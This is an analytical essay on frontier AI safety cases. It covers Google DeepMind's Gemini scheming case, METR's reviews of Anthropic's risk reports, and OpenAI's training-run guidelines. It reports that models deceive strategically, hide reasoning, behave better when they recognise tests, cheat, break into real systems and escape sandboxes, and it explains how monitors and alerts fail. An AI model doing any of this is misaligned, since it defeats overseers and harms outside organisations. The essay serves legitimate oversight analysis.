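How much this counts against Google DeepMind depends on what the document was for. Researchers often publish a method and list its weaknesses so that others can improve it, and this paper succeeded by that standard. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, though they acknowledge that its shortcomings reflect the state of the field. The gaps are serious if the company relied on the document to deploy a model.

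The reviewers also chose a standard that no safety case based on tests could meet. They say that systems capable of severe harm typically need a failure probability of around one in a billion. To show that by testing alone, at 95% confidence, a developer would need about three billion trials without a failure. Because every feasible safety case would fail this standard, readers learn little from the fact that Google DeepMind's did. The more informative findings concern flaws that Google DeepMind could have avoided with ordinary effort, such as failing to define severe harm and giving no examples for the oversight premise.

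Members of the same group later found their own standard hard to meet. In their August 2026 safety case for the fictional robotics company, they set a target of one in 10,000 but did not derive it or assess their confidence in it, and they left several serious doubts unresolved. They had 12 weeks and treated the result as a draft, so these shortcomings are understandable. But they suggest that some of the gaps in Google DeepMind's safety case come from the difficulty of the task.

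Of the three conditions for substance, the Gemini case best meets the first, because the model could have passed the tests. Skilled people with a motive to refute the case tried to do so, but only after publication and without inside access. It is unknown whether any decision depended on the case. The review came too late to affect one, as it is dated 27 April 2026, almost a year after the safety case, which its authors expected to last about four months.

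### What happened next

Google DeepMind appears not to have published a reply. Google had meanwhile reused the argument that severe harm requires both situational awareness and stealth, citing it in its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro. Google reported that the model solved three of the eleven situational awareness tests and one of four stealth tests, although the report elsewhere mentions five stealth tests.

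The argument also affected how the company interpreted a warning. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google's experts accepted that this could affect users but thought it very unlikely to cause severe harm, because the model was not capable enough at stealth and situational awareness. They used the argument's conclusion as a premise and did not mention, in that passage, the unresolved doubts about it that Google DeepMind's own researchers had published six months earlier.

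The testers measured propensity, or what a model tends to do, whereas the safety case concerns only what a model can do. The reviewers noticed this limit in their first reading but did not pursue it. Later research has begun to address it. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports misbehaviour in about 2% to 3% of simulated scenarios, and more reasoning about scheming in Gemini 3 models than in Gemini 2.5. These tests have a similar weakness, because Gemini sometimes recognised that it was being tested and usually behaved more safely when it did.

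Ten days before the date on the review, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) made stealth and situational awareness one of its lower, tracked levels. A model that reaches this level can now go ahead if safeguards reduce the risk enough, or if Google thinks the model is very unlikely to have dangerous propensities. This ties the tests to a decision, which the old framework did not do. But Google also no longer has to write a safety case about scheming, the subject of its best-known safety case, unless the model reaches a critical level for automating AI research.

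Later reports vary in how much reasoning they contain. Google published only a short summary of its framework tests for Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to the commentary *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a long chapter on loss of control, with separate sections on the assessment's scope and key assumptions. The reviewers found these among the hardest things to establish for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

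In August 2026 Barrett and colleagues tested whether a customer could reuse the Gemini 2.5 case, and found that their fictional robotics company could not. The company wanted to keep damage below $10 million, a hundredth of the threshold the reviewers had used, and it had no reason to assume that its own oversight matched Google's, which does not come with access to Gemini. Barrett and colleagues concluded that the supposed inability argument was really a control argument, because it depended on the people and systems watching the model.

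The reviewers recommend that developers publish the conditions under which a model's safety case holds, as suppliers of certified components do in other industries. A true inability case would be more useful to customers because it would hold wherever they used the model, but the reviewers expect such arguments to fail for the most capable systems. The alternative would be to argue that a model is safe everywhere because its aims are good, and the reviewers know of no developer that has published such a case.

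## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has reviewed four of Anthropic's reports on catastrophic risk since October 2025. It agreed each time that the risk was low, but it became more critical of the arguments. Like a safety case, each report argues from evidence to a claim about how large the risk is, though Anthropic doesn't use that term. METR had better access than the outsiders who reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case, because it read confidential text and could usually question staff. Since Anthropic has written the same kind of document several times, the series is also a test of whether such documents become routine.

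### A trial run in 2025

Anthropic wrote the first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), as practice for duties that its policy might later impose. The report assessed the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which were already in use. It defined sabotage as actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible.

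The argument rested on three claims: Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that lasted from one interaction to the next. Anthropic then applied these claims to nine routes to harm, such as poisoning the training data of later models.

METR began work on 20 August 2025. Anthropic gave it the full text of the risk report, including passages withheld from the public, along with a draft internal review and samples of data from alignment tests. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions, for example that training had not penalised the model for writing down misaligned reasoning. To check Anthropic's answers, METR got permission to interview employees who had not seen those answers, but it completed only one interview before publishing its review.

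The checklist led to the most important correction because METR questioned one of Anthropic's answers. Anthropic had first answered that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Such pressure matters because Anthropic's monitoring depended partly on reading that reasoning, and a model penalised for writing down bad intentions may just learn not to write them down.

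METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees with Anthropic's conclusion, but METR thought Opus 4 could have learned to conceal misaligned reasoning, or to recognise tests, without ever saying so. METR considered this unlikely to create much risk, partly because the model's abilities were limited.

### Four claims about Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026 Anthropic published a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and again rated the risk "very low but not negligible". METR read the five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. The argument now had four general claims, which METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assesses one by one:

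| Anthropic's claim | METR's position | A weakness METR found |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Current training methods are relatively unlikely to produce dangerous, consistent goals | Mostly agrees | Anthropic considered mainly one stage of training, but others could also produce such goals |
| 2. The alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Agrees | Anthropic did not specify how much misbehaviour would have counted as evidence |
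| 3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Uncertain | The model may recognise that test scenarios are artificial |
| 4. Opus 4.6 cannot reason secretly or plan well enough to do ambitious harm under existing safeguards | Agrees | Anthropic had few direct measurements of these abilities |

Claim 1 provides a starting estimate of the chance that Opus 4.6 has dangerous goals, and the clean test result in claim 2 should lower it. But the result is informative only if claim 3 is true, since a model that could fool the tests would pass them whatever its goals were. If the starting estimate is 10%, for example, a clean result lowers it to about 1% if the tests would expose nine in ten models with dangerous goals, but only to about 5% if they would expose half. Because METR was unsure about claim 3, its agreement with claim 2 is weak evidence by itself.

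METR had other reasons to doubt the tests. It knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, which suggested there might be more. While measuring the models' abilities, it had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it had not checked the two models in the same way.

If the first three claims failed, the argument would depend on claim 4. METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had given too little evidence about the limits of the model's abilities, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR wanted predictions that a test could refute, such as a list of long tasks that Opus 4.6 would fail.

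METR still accepted the overall conclusion, but said it was more confident because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic could not have had that evidence when it decided to release the model, so METR's agreement does not show that the company's argument was good enough to justify the release.

Anthropic sent a revised report on 3 March, and METR dropped two of its eight significant issues and six of its 15 minor ones but left the rating unchanged. The two significant issues it dropped were the narrow focus in claim 1 and Anthropic's failure to spell out which abilities sabotage would require. An author can address both by explaining more, but most of the remaining significant issues required new experiments, such as measuring how often the model recognised a test and how that changed its behaviour.

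### A survey of sixteen employees

Two weeks after the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic published its first company-wide risk report under the new policy, the February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026). A short section covers automated research, which could cause sudden shifts of power or speed up AI progress. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of the company's researchers.

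The company's tests now barely supported that argument. Opus 4.6 reached or came close to the maximum on most tasks in one internal set. On another it scored 0.613, and Anthropic considered that test able to rule out the ability of an entry-level researcher only if the score was below 0.6. The test could therefore no longer rule out that ability, though the score didn't prove the model had it. Anthropic disclosed the score but kept its conclusion, which now rested mainly on the survey.

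The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 45% would have chosen the same answer as one who put it at zero, so sixteen such answers cannot show that the chance is very low.

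The wording may also have influenced the answers. The survey told staff that it would help rule a higher safety level in or out, and a heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". Five people initially gave answers that implied more risk, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. Following up only with people who gave worrying answers can lower the number of such answers but not raise it. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

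Anthropic reported that none of the 16 survey respondents thought the model met the threshold. METR then learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had made the same mistake in its earlier review, where it wrote that all five had changed their answers to no. It caught the error only because it examined the same survey again for the second report.

The argument itself also had a gap, because Anthropic had ruled out only full automation. AI could speed up research enormously before automating all of it, for example if models ran every experiment while people chose the general direction.

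METR judged the evidence inadequate to establish the conclusion. It would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the original report alone, but by then it also had its own test results, and after months of public use nobody had credibly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field of research.

METR finished two versions of its review on 27 April, one of the existing text and one of the text it expected after corrections. The second omits one significant issue, the miscounted answer, and one minor issue. METR recommends that readers use the first version of the review, which keeps a later correction from hiding that the original text was wrong. By 27 April, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the section nor the review covered.

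### From "very low" to "low"

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic published its next risk report, covering the period up to 15 July. Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). But it thought the evidence could still plausibly support a "very low" rating.

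Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during hacking tests built by the same outside partner. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. The models may therefore have believed their targets were not real, so the incidents are weak evidence of dangerous goals but stronger evidence that a model could break into a real system without the company noticing.

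The fourth incident, in January 2026, bears on the earlier reports because it involved an early version of Opus 4.6, the model whose lack of major incidents METR counted in its favour that March. METR was referring to public use of the finished model, so the incident does not contradict it. But a lack of reported incidents is reassuring only if someone would have found any that occurred. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts in July but missed the incident because the search did not cover a set of transcripts in which the model also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic found the incident in August while gathering material for METR, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident of similar severity.

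The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) replaces the four claims about Opus 4.6 with eight. The central one is that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is present throughout their behaviour and that nobody has discovered. Anthropic supports it with four sub-claims:

- Experience with earlier Claude models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely.
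- Experiments with deliberately harmful training suggest that it is somewhat unlikely.
- It is somewhat unlikely that the training Anthropic actually used produced it.
- Given the results of the alignment assessment, it is unlikely to be present.

None of the four reasons is strong enough on its own to support the conclusion "very unlikely". Together they could be, but they may share a weakness. If models can tell when they are being tested, Anthropic may have misjudged both its earlier and its current models, which would undermine the first and last reasons. Anthropic's own list of limitations includes the possibility that its models recognise tests more often than it believes.

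Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

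METR was thus relying on an inability argument, much as it had for Opus 4 a year earlier, so its agreement about the July models is weak evidence about their successors. The doubt about Anthropic's methods is more serious. If those methods could not detect a higher risk, Anthropic might have published the same rating even if the risk had been higher. Anthropic did change the rating in August, but it cited incidents in cybersecurity tests, and its alignment assessment had not prompted the change.

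In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### What the criticism changed

For the first three reports, a reader can compare METR's criticisms before and after Anthropic responded:

| Report | Issues before revision | Issues after revision | Did the conclusion change? |
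|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October 2025 | 6 significant, 17 minor | 3 significant, 9 minor | No |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 8 significant, 15 minor | 6 significant, 9 minor | No |
| Automated research, February 2026 | 5 significant, 4 minor | 4 significant, 3 minor | No |

Anthropic's answers and revisions removed about a third of the significant issues and two-fifths of the minor ones. The pilot figures slightly understate the effect, because some of the issues in the final review were new. Criticism changed the wording in all three rounds. It changed the analysis most clearly in the first, when Anthropic investigated the training pressure. It did not change any conclusions, and METR did not ask Anthropic to change them.

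METR never used its most severe label, "critical", but that doesn't show that the reports' arguments were good. An issue is critical only if it makes METR disagree with a report's main conclusion, so a report with a very poor argument can receive no critical issues if METR has other reasons to believe the conclusion. METR wrote that without outside evidence it would have requested much more information about automated research, and would have called some issues critical if the answers had been unsatisfactory. METR therefore supplied part of the proof of safety, which in a safety case is the developer's responsibility.

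### Signs of routine

The first three reports share a lot of material. Eight of the pilot's nine routes to harm reappear in the Opus 4.6 report, and the February risk report repeats the Opus 4.6 report's four claims. All three rate the risk of sabotage as "very low but not negligible" or close to that. Some repetition is reasonable, since reports would be hard to compare if their categories changed every few months. METR's reviews also reuse headings, definitions and descriptions of the process.

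Anthropic's risk rating stayed the same between 2025 and February 2026, but its arguments for the rating changed. In 2025 its first claim was that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, especially those that required more than tens of minutes of independent work. By February 2026 the company described Opus 4.6 as highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that would take a human specialist hours. The newer model no longer had many of the limitations that had made Opus 4 seem safe. The published text does not show whether Anthropic found good new reasons for the rating or looked for reasons to keep a rating it already had.

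Anthropic's omission of one assumption from the Opus 4.6 report is harder to defend. The pilot report depended on the assumption that no other major AI developer used Claude on a large scale, since such a developer might have weaker safeguards. METR noticed the omission and asked Anthropic to restore the assumption. This issue is not among those METR removed after the March revision. In the February risk report, Anthropic said it expected substantial use of Opus 4.6 by major technology companies, including some other frontier developers. Anthropic may have dropped the assumption just as it was becoming false, when readers most needed to see it.

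The reports have also grown longer. The part on sabotage and misalignment went from 45 pages in February to at least 67 in August. Much of the new material describes how Anthropic monitors internal use of its models and tests that monitoring, both of which METR had asked about in earlier reviews. The extra pages give specialists more to examine, but fewer other people will read them.

The August report also includes Claude's review of Anthropic's risk assessment. Such a review may catch errors of reasoning, but it isn't independent evidence about whether Claude is trustworthy.

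### Signs of substance

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic failed to run its blocking filters on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. The filters are meant to stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. A company that only wanted to complete a form would be unlikely to disclose this failure, as Anthropic did in August.

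This failure was still going on when Anthropic published the February report, which lists real-time filters among the protections for its most capable models. The Nimrod safety case had a similar fault, since it listed fire protection that one compartment did not have. Anthropic found its own mistake and published it before any known disaster, which is how a periodic report should work. METR could not have caught the mistake in the spring because it did not review the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons. Readers who see that an outsider reviewed "the report" could easily miss this gap.

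Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, discusses other problems in the August report, including an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources and a production training run that trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour. Anthropic had also exposed models' written reasoning to pressure from grading, the same kind of problem that METR uncovered with its question in 2025. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting this again, but METR's question, though the right one, evidently did not resolve the problem.

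The changed rating is further evidence of substance, because it shows that the conclusion was not fixed. It would be stronger evidence if Anthropic had defined beforehand what separates "very low" from "low". Without that definition, outsiders cannot tell whether four break-ins should have moved the rating by one step or two, or whether the rating should have been higher from the start.

### Whether a decision depended on a report

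No public evidence shows that any of these reports delayed, changed or stopped a deployment. The pilot covered models that customers were already using. METR finished its review of the Opus 4.6 report weeks after the model's public release. It published its reviews of the August report 67 and 83 days after the report came out.

The timing affected METR's conclusions as well as their usefulness. METR accepted the February conclusion about automated research partly because of evidence from months of public use. A reviewer deciding before the launch would not have had that evidence, and METR's account suggests they might have rejected the conclusion.

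In the February report, Anthropic used a cost-benefit test to justify its continued development and deployment. It reasoned that the risks were low and that its activities kept the company in a position to do beneficial things. The argument concerns the company as a whole and would support almost any release whose risks Anthropic rated as low. Readers cannot tell from it which finding would have changed the decision about Opus 4.6.

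The closest thing to such a decision concerns an internal model that Anthropic calls Model 2. Axios reported in August that the company did not plan to release it, although it appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, Anthropic's top model. But Axios also reported that Anthropic was not slowing development broadly, and a company can have many reasons not to release a model. Keeping Model 2 private would also not remove most of the misalignment risk, because Anthropic considers its own use of its models more likely to cause catastrophic harm than customers' use.

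This is also why METR's June 2026 progress report favours periodic assessments of a whole company over assessments of one model at its public release. A model can do serious damage inside the company before any customer has access to it. But a periodic assessment, unlike one at launch, isn't naturally tied to a decision. The developer would have to state in advance what it will stop doing if the assessment goes badly, such as giving a model access to its training code.

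### Who controls the reviewer

Anthropic chose METR, decided what to show it, and had the power to block several of its reviews. Anthropic checked the pilot review before publication under a nondisclosure agreement. METR informally understood that this check was meant to prevent leaks of confidential information, not to approve conclusions. Anthropic had an explicit general veto over the reviews published in March, May and October 2026. It let METR announce that the first two were under way, so people would have noticed if they had never appeared. There is no sign that Anthropic used its position to soften a conclusion. The only redaction in the published reviews up to October came in March, when METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less about how Opus 4.6 differed from Opus 4.5.

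METR's access has varied a great deal. It could question staff in the first three rounds, but it based the October review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team (Kanehiro Akinai, 2026, in the Japanese outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun). Anthropic cannot veto the risk analysis that these METR staff publish. It can still redact confidential information, but METR can disclose that material was redacted and whether it affected a finding.

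Evidence that Anthropic withholds from the public has become more important to METR's conclusions. Anthropic redacted some text from the pilot report to prevent misuse or protect commercial secrets (Anthropic, 2025). METR thought these redactions were reasonable, and persuaded Anthropic to describe some of the missing information about the computing power behind Opus 4. The redacted passages in the Opus 4.6 report had little influence on METR's view.

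Anthropic's private answers sometimes made METR more confident and sometimes less. Its explanation of how it had scanned its training environments led METR to downgrade a significant issue to a minor one. Anthropic also admitted to flaws in a sabotage test and said that Opus 4.6 was probably worse at covert sabotage than reported. This slightly eased METR's concern about the model's abilities, but it also made METR suspect that there were undiscovered errors in other experiments. By October, the withheld examples had led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

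The balance shifted further in November. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's judgement about what it meant.

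How far to trust that judgement is disputed. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to the company to be a meaningful check, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that conflict-of-interest rules would probably bar an accountant with such ties from auditing a client.

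Gyges is right about authority. Britain's offshore inspectors could refuse to let a platform operate, whereas METR can only publish its objections, and Anthropic could have blocked publication for three of the reviews. The evidence about independence is mixed. METR called an Anthropic report "far from adequate" and suggested that the company's models might have crossed a warning threshold, which a captured reviewer would be unlikely to do. But METR has also agreed with Anthropic's overall rating in every round, as a captured reviewer would. A second reviewer with the same access and no social ties to the company could help show whether the evidence justified that agreement.

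## OpenAI's safety cases for training runs

METR published most of its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports when customers were already using the models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, proposes asking for the safety argument much earlier, while a model is still in training. It calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, with full safety cases as the eventual aim. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts many tasks and a grader rewards its better attempts.

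Earlier in the year, OpenAI's models had left their test environments and reached other organisations' systems. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reported that, months beforehand, two employees had told top executives they feared the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, and that the executives ignored them.

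OpenAI's previous rules, including the governance framework it published in May (OpenAI, 2026), applied mainly to deployment. The older Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development only for models with "Critical" capability. But a model that escapes during a test can do damage before any deployment rule applies to it.

### From the safety case to the veto

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it is still writing a framework to codify its "initial guidelines". Some press coverage made the procedure sound more settled. The fullest summary, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, presents the guidelines as requirements, though it adds that OpenAI was still putting them into practice and expected to revise them in the following weeks. *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports the same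 main points.

As 卜 describes it, the procedure works like this:

1. The safety case covers alignment training, containment and monitoring.
2. Someone else writes a dissent report, which looks for flaws in the argument and gives a separate assessment of the risk.
3. The training team replies to the dissent report.
4. Senior leaders review the safety case. They include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any of them can veto the run.
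5. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time, the affected run pauses automatically. If a new finding might invalidate the safety case, such as a security flaw, the company immediately starts its plan for pausing every affected run.

In their performance reviews, the leaders responsible for a run also answer for its safety case and for the response to any incident. Internal oversight bodies such as the board's Safety and Security Committee can see the safety case, and auditors get enough access to check whether it is valid.

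The technical content is fairly specific. For alignment training, people and automated tools review the training data, and AI agents look for faulty tasks that a model could score well on by cheating. The company also tracks whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour. For containment, red teams keep attacking the sandbox (the closed environment where the model runs) and the systems around it, and the company keeps tamper-proof records of the agents' actions. The monitoring has to catch a high share of known kinds of misbehaviour.

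Suppose Larch's developer used this procedure for a run that trains Larch to work as an agent. The training team argues that the sandbox will contain Larch and that the monitor will detect any escape. The dissenter points out that the team tested the monitor only on familiar misbehaviour, and puts the risk of an undetected escape at 5%, ten times the team's figure. The team then has to test the monitor on unfamiliar misbehaviour or explain why 5% is too high.

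Training is meant to change a model's abilities, so a safety case for a training run faces a difficulty that one for a finished model does not. Larch might be unable to leave the sandbox in the first week but able to in the fourth. The safety case therefore has to cover versions of the model that do not exist yet, or specify when the team must stop the run and test again.

### The failures each step could prevent

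Most of these steps correspond to a failure that has already happened, at OpenAI or elsewhere:

| Step | Failure it could prevent | Where something similar happened |
|---|---|---|
| Safety case before training continues | The company justifies a model it has already finished | Google DeepMind published its scheming case after releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Dissent report | The authors see only the evidence they want | Everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe |
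| Written reply | Managers ignore a warning | The two OpenAI employees' emails |
| Separate vetoes | Colleagues overrule the one person who objects | None of the incidents in the public record clearly fits |
| Performance reviews | Leaders put the schedule ahead of safety | OpenAI executives wanted quick tests so that models would launch on time |
| Access for the committee and auditors | The document describes protections that are not working | Anthropic listed filters that it was not running on contractors' conversations |
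| Pause on new findings | The safety case goes out of date | Nobody reopened the Nimrod's case after a duct ruptured |

Requiring a written reply addresses the failure that the New York Times described, in which the two employees noticed a weakness and OpenAI's executives did not act on it. The requirement would not have made the executives agree with the warning, but they would have had to answer it, and their answer would have been on record when the models escaped.

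The dissent report may matter most where everyone shares a mistaken belief. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. In effect, OpenAI had relied on an inability argument to leave the model unmonitored. Vetoes would not have helped if every leader had made the same mistake, but someone assigned to attack the argument might have asked how OpenAI knew what the model could not do.

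Much depends on whether this person comes from the same team or a different one, and 卜's Chinese wording could mean either. A teammate understands the run better but may have to keep working with the people who wrote the safety case, while an outsider has less to lose by objecting but may miss more. Neither press summary reports any reward for dissenters who find a serious flaw.

The vetoes are a real change from the Preparedness Framework, under which OpenAI's safety advisers can only make recommendations. Suppose each of three leaders has a 50% chance of recognising an unsafe run. If they judge independently, at least one will object 87.5% of the time, whereas a majority would object only 50% of the time. The advantage shrinks if they all rely on the same document and want the model trained. Vetoes would also block about 27% of safe runs if each leader wrongly objected to one in ten, and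 colleagues would soon press the leaders to object less often.

One of the three vetoes may add little independent scrutiny. It belongs to a head or vice-president of research, and IT之家 lists the same positions among the leaders responsible for training runs. If one person holds the veto and is also responsible for the run, that person decides whether to veto their own project.

Performance reviews could also backfire. Managers who get worse reviews after incidents have a reason to prevent them, but also a reason to classify fewer events as incidents. Alek Westover (2026) raises a similar worry in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, arguing that safety cases that can block a release discourage companies from running tests where their models might misbehave. Giving managers credit for reporting problems early would reduce the risk of reviews backfiring, but neither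 summary mentions doing this.

The automatic pause is harder to evade because it does not depend on anyone's judgement. However, it triggers when nobody acknowledges an alert, so staff can prevent it by acknowledging the alert without investigating. Suppose a run produces a million transcripts, ten of which show dangerous behaviour, and the monitor wrongly flags one harmless transcript in a thousand. Staff would get about 1,000 false alarms, and fewer than one alert in 100 would be real. They may start to acknowledge alerts without reading them.

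OpenAI has at least committed resources to monitoring, which suggests it wanted more than a better document. Constantin reports that OpenAI's newer system uses about 20% extra computing power and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. OpenAI made it compulsory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models in August, before it published the guidelines.

### No outsider can refuse

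Only OpenAI employees can veto a training run. Auditors may be able to show that a safety case is wrong, but neither press summary reports that they can stop the run. Westover describes a stricter arrangement, in which a company must halt development if outside auditors find its argument unconvincing and can resume only after addressing their concerns.

Westover doubts that even this would work at present. He argues that nobody knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under great pressure to let development continue. Dangerous projects would then carry on with "a stamp of approval". If he is right about outside auditors, the problem should be worse for a company's own leaders, who have more to lose from a delay.

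Another of Westover's objections applies less to OpenAI's procedure. He criticises safety cases that block only dangerous deployments, because a company can create danger before it deploys anything, for example by letting a hostile state steal its methods. OpenAI's procedure covers training, and a new security flaw can trigger a pause. But the procedure would fully meet his objection only if the safety case also had to address theft, and the summaries describe security mainly as a way to contain the model.

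OpenAI has not published a standard for how convincing a safety case must be. It acknowledges that developers will struggle to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge in complex ways. Without a standard, a leader who thinks a run carries a 2% risk of a serious escape has to persuade colleagues both that the figure is right and that 2% is too much, while expensive computers sit idle. A limit agreed in advance would settle whether 2% is too much. The planned framework could include such a limit, and OpenAI has separately promised to work with other leading developers on voluntary industry standards.

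OpenAI also hasn't published a completed safety case for a training run. According to 卜, the company intends to notify affected outsiders promptly after a serious misalignment incident and to publish its findings once an investigation ends. The public would then learn about some of the arguments that failed, but not the ones OpenAI accepted. OpenAI has good reason to keep some details private, since a full account of a sandbox's weak points could help an attacker or end up in a model's training data. It could still publish the main claims, the dissenter's chief objections and the decision, so that outsiders could challenge them, as they did Google DeepMind's safety case.

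### Three dismissals and a resignation

Three days after publishing the guidelines, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Wang had co-led its safety cases programme. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by critics of the dismissals, dates them to two days after the White House accord of 29 September, or 1 October. That fits OpenAI's public statement on 9 October that it had parted with the three "last week", quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

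| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 September | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calls "employee-like access" for independent evaluators "a great idea" |
| 28 September | OpenAI publishes the guidelines |
| 29 September | The New York Times reports on the ignored warnings; OpenAI's president signs the White House accord |
| 1 October | OpenAI dismisses the three researchers |
| 2 October | The Wall Street Journal reports the dismissals |
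| 3 October | The Atlantic publishes an essay by David Robinson, who has resigned from OpenAI |
| 8 October | The three researchers post their letter |
| 9 October | OpenAI defends the dismissals |
| 18 November | OpenAI publishes an account of how it manages risk |

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI gave few specifics.

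The researchers dispute this account. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face break-in, and says OpenAI told him the problem was how he communicated with METR. Balesni was working on an agreement between companies to keep models' reasoning readable, and says he was told that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang had opened a sensitive email in an executive's account. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three explain that OpenAI had given her access for recruitment and failed to remove it when she asked, and that she reported the mistake within minutes.

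Outsiders cannot tell who is right. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist until July, accepted that safety researchers should not be free to disclose any technical secret they like. But he thought the public needed to know what kind of information the three had allegedly mishandled, according to *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿.

How the dismissals affect other employees depends partly on what those employees believe about them, whether or not it is true. Korbak and colleagues write that staff used to raise concerns and disagree openly, but that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to do so. They argue that if conduct that was normal a month earlier can now end a career, everyone has to guess what is allowed. An engineer deciding how harsh to make a dissent report might well take that into account.

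This is weaker evidence about dissent reports than it seems, because the authors had just lost their jobs and did not survey the people who stayed. The dispute was also about access to sensitive information and contact with outsiders, whereas a dissenter writes an internal report at the company's request. An employee could feel safe criticising a training run to the chief scientist but be afraid to describe the same problem to METR.

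The dismissals matter more directly for the auditors' role. Auditors learn the most from employees who will explain what a document leaves out, and those employees need to know what they may say. Korbak and colleagues therefore ask OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. They also ask it to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, and fear that it will use the dismissals as an excuse to reduce auditors' access. Their letter gives no evidence that OpenAI has done this.

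The letter also warns that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, and Korbak had been investigating why this had happened to one family of OpenAI's models. Monitoring is one of the three parts of the safety case, so any honest dissent report should now include this as a defeater, and the three dismissed researchers were unusually well placed to write such a report.

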